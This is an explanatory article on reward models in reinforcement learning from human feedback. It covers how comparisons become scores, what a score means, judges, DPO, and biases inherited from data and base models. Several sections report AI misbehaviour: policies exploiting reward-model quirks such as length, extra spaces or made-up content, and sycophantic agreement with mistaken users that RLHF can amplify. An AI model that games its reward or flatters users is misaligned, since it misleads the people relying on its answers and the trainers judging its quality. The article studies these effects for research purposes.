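# General and single-principle reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

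## What does a reward model do, and what does its score mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict huge quantities of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model contains a lot of information, but it may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. RLHF is one of the main ways to turn this model into an assistant.

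Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, the reward model, to score the responses of the model being trained. The reward model takes a prompt (a user's request, with any earlier conversation) and a response, and returns a single number that predicts how much people would prefer that response. Training requires a score for every response, and there are far more responses than people could read. Most reward models are general, so their scores reflect helpfulness, accuracy, tone, safety and whatever else influenced the people who made the judgements. A smaller group scores responses against one stated principle, such as honesty or harmlessness. The same training method can produce both kinds. In its usual form, it produces scores that rank responses to the same prompt but can't be compared across prompts.

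### Three stages of training

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, established the standard form of the pipeline. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) started with the language model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to provide the human judgements.

In the first stage, contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts and produced a model that answers questions in roughly the right manner. That model later served as the reference model, the fixed version against which the team measured all further change.

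Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains between six pairs (for four responses) and 36 (for nine), and each pair became a comparison with a label for the better response. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these comparisons. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion, but reward models of that size sometimes trained unstably and needed far more compute to run.

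The third stage trains the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. In RLHF, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. The policy writes a response to one of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This stage uses no human labels. The reward model gives a single score after the last token, so the score doesn't show how much each sentence contributed to it.

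Left alone, this process would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, including text unlike anything the contractors ever compared. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

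$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To estimate it, one draws responses from the policy, computes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averages the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that has shifted to 0.73 and 0.27 has moved 0.11 nats, and one that always gives the first response has moved 0.69 nats. Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, it rises a lot when the policy writes responses that the reference model would almost never write, but only a little when the policy merely stops writing some responses.

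*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point and limits how far it can move to raise its score.

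The contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time. Performance on some standard language benchmarks fell during the pipeline's third stage, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in more training on ordinary text prediction.

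### From Atari games to the training runs of 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used for language. The paper addressed goals that are easy to recognise but very hard to write down. Anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip, but nobody has a formula for a good one. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, a neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and the agent trained against that function. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as the backflip.

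Stiennon and colleagues then applied the idea to text, training models to summarise Reddit posts using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues extended the task from summarising to following instructions of all kinds.

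The reward model has a narrower job in 2026 because much of the reinforcement learning that developers now run uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned approximation of human preferences. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage, and its own runs use no KL penalty. The penalty exists partly to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, a reason that mostly no longer applies when a program checks the result.

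A program cannot check whether an explanation is clear, a condolence letter tactful or a story good, so developers still use learned reward models for such qualities. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a typical sequence of training. The main stage uses verifiable rewards across many environments, the next covers software engineering, and the last uses RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. Many recipes also split the training among several models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a pattern that spread in 2026, in which developers train several specialist models and then combine their skills by distillation, which means training one student model to learn from all of them. The specialists in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) include an "alignment teacher", which NVIDIA trained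 mainly by RLHF for chat ability and agreement with human preferences.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no reinforcement learning loop. It still contains a kind of reward model, implicit in the policy's probabilities. DPO is far simpler, but Lambert judges that methods based on reinforcement learning are still better.

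### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on people's choices between two responses. Christiano and colleagues asked for choices because in some domains people found them easier to give than numerical scores, and the choices were just as useful for training. Some later projects also ask people how much better the chosen response is, on scales of up to eight steps, though Lambert notes that before training, developers usually keep only which response was chosen.

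To get from choices to numbers, reward models borrow a formula from statistics that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response has a hidden strength, a positive number $p$, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

A neural network more naturally produces numbers that can be negative, so write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ can take any value. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

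$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The score of a response is its $r$. Two equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Read backwards, the gap is the logarithm of the odds. Chess players will recognise the scheme, since Elo ratings work in the same way: a difference in rating predicts the chance of winning, and a rating by itself predicts nothing until one names an opponent.

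The network that computes $r$ is a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The new one, called the scalar head, is a small linear layer that multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results to give one number. It usually uses the state at the final token, because the model processes text from left to right and only then has processed the whole prompt and response. Developers commonly start from the fine-tuned model of the first stage, so the reward model can already process language and only needs to be trained to score responses.

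Training adjusts the weights so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 0.73. If the annotator chose the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the annotator chose. The correction is also larger when the prediction is further off. Training widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 if the annotator chose the first response, and narrows it in proportion to 0.73 if the annotator chose the second.

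Disagreement among annotators keeps the scores of a pair from drifting apart forever, even though a wider gap always reduces the loss when the label agrees. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is 0.58 if A scores 1 point higher than B, but 0.67 if A scores 2 points higher, because the wider gap adds more loss on the 27 labels for B than it removes on the 73 for A. The average loss is lowest when the gap matches the true split, which is why the gap can be read as a probability.

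Real datasets rarely hold 100 opinions on a pair, so the model must estimate the split from similar pairs, and it can fail by memorising the training data instead. Ouyang and colleagues found that a single pass over their shuffled comparisons made the reward model overfit, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting. Lambert reports that one pass through the data is still the most common practice.

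Disagreement between labelers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, the team split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%. A reward model can therefore predict a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor can and still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Christiano and colleagues had built some of this noise into the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however different the two clips are.

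### What the score means

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 1, the predicted preference at 0.73 and the loss unchanged. The training data therefore contain no information about where the scale's zero point should be.

Because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing how well the model fits the comparisons. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a programming question 1.2 and 0.2, and two poems about autumn 7.2 and 6.2. These scores don't show that the poems are better as poems than the answers are as answers, because lowering both poems' scores by six points would fit every comparison equally well. In practice, one network scores all the prompts, so the constants won't be random, and the model may well give higher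 scores on easy prompts than on hard ones. But the training loss doesn't measure whether that pattern means anything.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, state this precisely. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. The second half is less obvious than the first, and it follows from a formula for the policy that solves the penalised objective exactly:

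$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Dividing these products by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding six points to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies each product and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

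The formula also shows how $\beta$ affects the policy. Suppose again that the reference model divides its probability evenly between the responses that score 1.2 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first response 73% of the time, matching the predicted preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the first more than 99.99% of the time. So when the penalty is weak, the policy almost always gives the first response, even though 27 people in 100 would prefer the second.

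The preference data don't determine which score counts as zero, so developers choose it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations. A positive InstructGPT score therefore means something like "better than a contractor's demonstration", but only on average over all prompts. On any one prompt, the zero point could be off by a point or two in either direction. The scale is less arbitrary than the zero point, because doubling every difference between scores changes the predicted probabilities. However, the best policy depends only on the ratio of the score to $\beta$, so a team that rescales its scores can recover the same policy by rescaling $\beta$ by the same factor.

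Scores can therefore be used to rank several responses to the same prompt, as is done when choosing among sampled answers in deployment. They can also be used to compare two policies by their average scores on the same set of prompts, since each prompt's offset appears in both averages and cancels when the averages are compared. Blocking every response that scores below zero, whatever the prompt, is not justified, because the offset can differ between prompts.

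A high score does not mean that an answer is correct, because the chosen response in a comparison only had to be better than its alternative. Lambert points out that in some comparisons every response is wrong. The model can still learn from such a pair that one error is worse than another. Some projects exclude very poor pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) let annotators at NVIDIA's data vendor mark both responses as too bad to compare, and excluded those judgements. It also dropped tasks on which annotators disagreed widely (10%) and those where the average showed no preference (22% of the samples). This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but a model trained on the remaining pairs learns the verdict of a fairly clear majority, so its score gaps will probably overstate how often a single person would agree with the model's preference.

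The reward model learns from pairs of responses, but the policy's training uses it to score one response at a time. This works because the network scores each response without seeing the other, and only the loss compares the two scores. Single scores always put responses in a consistent order. A 73% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A scores about 2 higher than C, and the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. People's preferences may not follow this pattern. They might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its warmth, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences. The model will settle on the compromise with the lowest loss, and its score won't show accuracy, brevity and warmth separately.

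### Other forms of reward model

Some developers train on ratings instead of pairs. Annotators grade each response by itself, say from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the model learns to predict the grade by minimising the squared error. A score from such a regression model has a fixed zero and can be compared across prompts to the extent that annotators used the scale consistently. But ratings are coarse. When annotators in the HelpSteer2 project gave two responses the same helpfulness grade, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

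Wang and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons on the same prompts and responses to test which kind of data makes the better reward model. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the comparisons scored 91.5, which rose to 92.7 when pairs with a strong preference were given more weight. Training the regression model further on the weighted pairs gave the best score, 93.7. The differences are small, and the choice between ratings and comparisons seems to matter less than having careful annotators and using everything they recorded.

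A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that reads the responses and writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one for the purpose. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. That recipe compares every pair of responses the policy wrote to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* instead compares each response with one fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it, so 16 responses need 16 comparisons. It also averages separate scores for the items of a rubric rather than using a single overall score from the judge.

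It is unsettled whether a judge's written reasoning is worth the extra computation. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) observes that scoring with a judge needs substantial computing hardware, in addition to the hardware used to generate responses and update the policy. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the Chinese model of that name, describes reward models that return only a score as efficient and steady, but easier for a policy to exploit through superficial patterns. It says judges are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more from one reading to the next. GLM-5's developers combined both with rule-based checks. *Kimi K2* (2025) similarly describes a model trained with verifiable rewards on some tasks and its own rubric-based grades on others.

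Direct tests show less benefit from reasoning. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a judge on their annotators' written justifications, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained to name the better response without a justification scored 90.0. Judges have improved since then. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies against judges of 4 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before answering and some of which answered at once, and measured each policy with an Elo-style rating. Special training for the answer-only judge raised the peak rating of the policies that learned from it from 476 to 961. Policies that learned from the trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that the untrained reasoning judge's policy had reached at the same step. Reasoning therefore did not help at the peak once the judges had special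 training. The paper also found that the judge with the best accuracy on a fixed test is not necessarily the best one to train against. This may be part of why developers use judges even though, as Lambert reports, they tend to score below ordinary reward models on benchmarks.

There are two further kinds of reward model for problems with a right answer. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, without needing pairs, and estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this estimate means the same thing on every problem. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an outcome model can give a high score to a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, while a process model needs step-by-step labels that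 are expensive to collect and sometimes hard to define.

The last form needs no separate network. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The first term compares how probable the response is under the trained policy and under the reference model. The second can't be computed in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in both scores of a Bradley-Terry comparison and cancels. This leaves an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies, which DPO puts directly into the ordinary loss. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of response A by 6 nats and lowered that of response B by 4. The implicit rewards are then 0.6 and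 −0.4, a gap of 1, so the policy, used as a reward model, predicts that people prefer A with probability 0.73.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that, under mild assumptions, any set of preferences a Bradley-Terry reward model can represent can also be represented by a log-ratio of two policies. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat training with PPO. However, Zhong and colleagues report that methods using this kind of implicit reward generally do worse than explicit reward models at reward modelling itself. A team that wants scores for ranking or filtering responses therefore has a reason to train a separate reward model, even if DPO is good enough for training the policy.

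## What does a general reward model encode?

A general reward model combines many qualities of a response into one score. A weighted sum gives a rough picture of how it does so:

$$r(x,y) \approx w_1 f_1(x,y) + w_2 f_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K f_K(x,y)$$

Each $f$ measures one quality of the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, such as its harmlessness or its length, and each $w$ is how much that quality adds to the score. Developers choose the annotators, the instructions and the responses to compare, but the weights are learned from the resulting comparisons rather than chosen. A real reward model is a neural network and can weigh the same quality differently on different prompts, so the sum is only an approximation.

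Researchers can still estimate the weights. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the texts for 19 features, then regressed an open reward model's scores on those labels. With the other features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than ineloquent text. An earlier version of the model, trained without HH-RLHF, had weights of −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. Training on HH-RLHF therefore moved the weights in the intended direction, but eloquence still raised the score.

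### How labels become weights

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of medicine. Response A answers directly, and response B tells the user to call a pharmacist. Out of 100 annotators, 60 value the direct answer and choose A, while 40 put safety first and choose B. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points in A's favour. It would learn the same gap if each annotator had a 60% chance of choosing A, so the score doesn't show whether the annotators had different priorities or were each unsure. The weight on safety also depends on how many of the annotators were cautious.

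Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. If raters prefer long answers on most prompts in a dataset because those prompts need detail, the model may learn to reward length itself, even on a prompt that needs one sentence.

The weights also differ a lot between datasets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They represented each response as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data using a few active features at a time, to find recurring differences. A language model described each difference in words, and a regression measured how much it changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

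On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which HH-RLHF's annotators disliked. Developers commonly merge several datasets, so the weight a reward model gives to refusals can depend on how many comparisons each dataset contributed.

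OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of judgements in noisy, heterogeneous datasets. The company says a drawback of this scale is that the models can pick up sycophancy or superficial stylistic preferences it didn't intend to encode.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so its weights come from that model as well as from the preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of the language model's tendencies survive the training on preferences.

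Their method relies on a reward model's ability to score any text. They gave the model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This produces a complete ranking, so nobody has to guess which responses to test. They tested 10 leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. Half of the 54 prompts asked about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into words of agency, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family").

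On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43, a medium effect. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In one pair of reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

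The difference is present before any reward training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already give these words different probabilities, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Christian and colleagues also treated Llama as if it were the result of training Gemma with RLHF, and calculated the implicit reward that would have produced it. They weighted each token's log-ratio by how likely the two models were to use it, so that junk tokens didn't dominate. "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting token scored below "Love". "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

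To see how much preference data it takes to remove the difference, the team trained its own reward models from Gemma and Llama with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. On a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data helped, and mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset mattered little. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons, and a Gemma-Llama pair from another team showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text.

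The patterns probably persist because few preference comparisons depend on whether love matters more than freedom, so the labels do little to change the base model's starting point. One-word answers are an unusual test, although the group's earlier work found the same patterns in somewhat longer responses. The experiments measured reward scores, not the behaviour of policies trained on them, so the effect on an assistant's ordinary answers is still unknown.

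### Length, style and confidence

The best-known unintended weight is on length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that across open preference datasets, annotators chose the longer response 56–63% of the time. That preference alone would justify a score gap of at most about half a point between longer and shorter responses. But the paper also reports that reward models trained on such data amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

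Length bias varies between reward models. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split a benchmark by whether the better response was longer or shorter. FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, picked the better response 95.1% of the time when it was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For INF, a 70-billion-parameter model, the two figures were 96.7% and 95.7%. INF still had trouble with style more broadly. On a harder test, it was right 92.8% of the time when the better response looked more polished and 52.4% when it looked plainer.

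Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. To separate the effect of length from that of correctness, they used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and too often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

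The same team tested how reward models score doubt by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer instead lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Scores also correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models' writing. These correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, but each reward model had some with absolute values between 0.2 and 0.4.

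All of these tests start from a suspected bias. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a search that doesn't need one. A language model proposes features, and the search keeps those that raise the reward model's score while lowering the rating from a separate judge. The search found that a leading Skywork reward model gave many responses higher scores when they had extra spaces between words, and that it often rewarded made-up content. Annotators presumably didn't prefer extra spaces, so some weights probably come from quirks of the network rather than anyone's preferences.

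### Sycophancy, from labels to policy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correcting. A common explanation is that annotators prefer responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested this explanation on three datasets of human choices. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. Its judgements about inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 92% of the time.

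In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. But for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much annotators prefer agreement therefore depends a lot on who they are and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even when annotators have good reasons to prefer agreement, because a dataset is full of valid claims, the model may still learn a broader link between agreement and reward.

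Current reward models do favour agreement with mistaken users. Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a suggested answer from the user and checked whether the model's preference followed it:

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
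| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | over 99% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

The second column should be zero, since each model had already ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. The AllenAI model has the best result when the user is right, but this may partly come from a general tendency to favor agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two corrections, doesn't show which group is better, so the bias must come from mixed pairs, which contain one of each. If annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, a Bradley-Terry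 model gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

More generally, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, agreement scores higher on average exactly when the average log-odds over mixed pairs favour it. Agreement can therefore win most pairs and still score lower on average. Suppose it wins 55% of the votes in nine mixed pairs and 5% in a tenth. The one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the average log-odds are negative and the reward model will favour correction.

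The next step is optimisation. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing with the false belief, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting responses. The probability of agreeing then changes by

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

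Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.41 points above every correction. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy agrees 27% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees 94% of the time, although annotators favoured agreement by only 60 to 40. Amplification is small if the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, because $p(1-p)$ in the formula is then close to zero. When optimisation is strong, the exponential makes extreme scores count most, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

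Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts in which the user was mistaken, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling more responses and choosing the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so optimisation against a general reward model can also make a policy more truthful. A policy trained with PPO was still more sycophantic overall than the model it started from. Shapira and colleagues also note that OpenAI blamed a regression in one of its deployed models on giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

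Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing responses to keep sycophancy at the reference model's level. The penalty is $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$, which is 0.41 points in the example. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and they didn't train a policy with it. They also conjecture that the tilt is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because people favour their own misconceptions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations and showed the smallest preference for agreement.

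### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Penalising an unwanted feature is an unreliable fix because features such as length, confidence and sycophancy are correlated with each other and with quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that reducing the weight on one can push the policy to exploit another.

One experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Some runs subtracted points for every token. With a penalty of eight points per hundred tokens, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but it fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its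 stated confidence became a worse guide to whether the answer was right. The penalty caused the drop in TriviaQA accuracy and the rise in confidence, since runs without it left both at their original levels.

The length penalty probably reduces hedging because hedges add words. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, and the penalty lowers those scores further. The experiment covers one small policy and one reward model, and it didn't show substitution everywhere, since sycophancy did not change significantly.

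Ordinary checks can miss this problem. A team usually measures a bias on a fixed set of responses, calculates a correction from that set and confirms that the correlation is gone. The policy then generates different responses, in which the same features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test confined to the fixed set can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution, even if it includes the true quality of every response. A team can distinguish the two by testing responses from policies trained with and without the correction and measuring other biases as well.

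They also re-tested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length bias, whether that bias had been towards longer or shorter answers. They surveyed 30 published debiasing studies, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

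### What debiasing achieves

The standard industry remedy is to curate the data. *Patterning in Practice* describes reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters whose developers selected 26 million comparisons from 40 million. The models achieved state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting. Smaller corrections can also help. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the Chatbot Arena examples that penalised refusals of harmful requests, safety on a reward model benchmark improved by 37% with no loss of overall performance.

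Other methods edit a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues collect pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge. The average difference between the model's internal states for the two versions gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then remove that direction from the state $h$ before it reaches the scalar head:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

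This reduced the length and hedging biases, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a point of its original 70.1%. It also worked when the models chose among 64 responses, cutting the average correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Every edit that reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones or did other damage, because the model represents the two kinds of agreement in much the same way.

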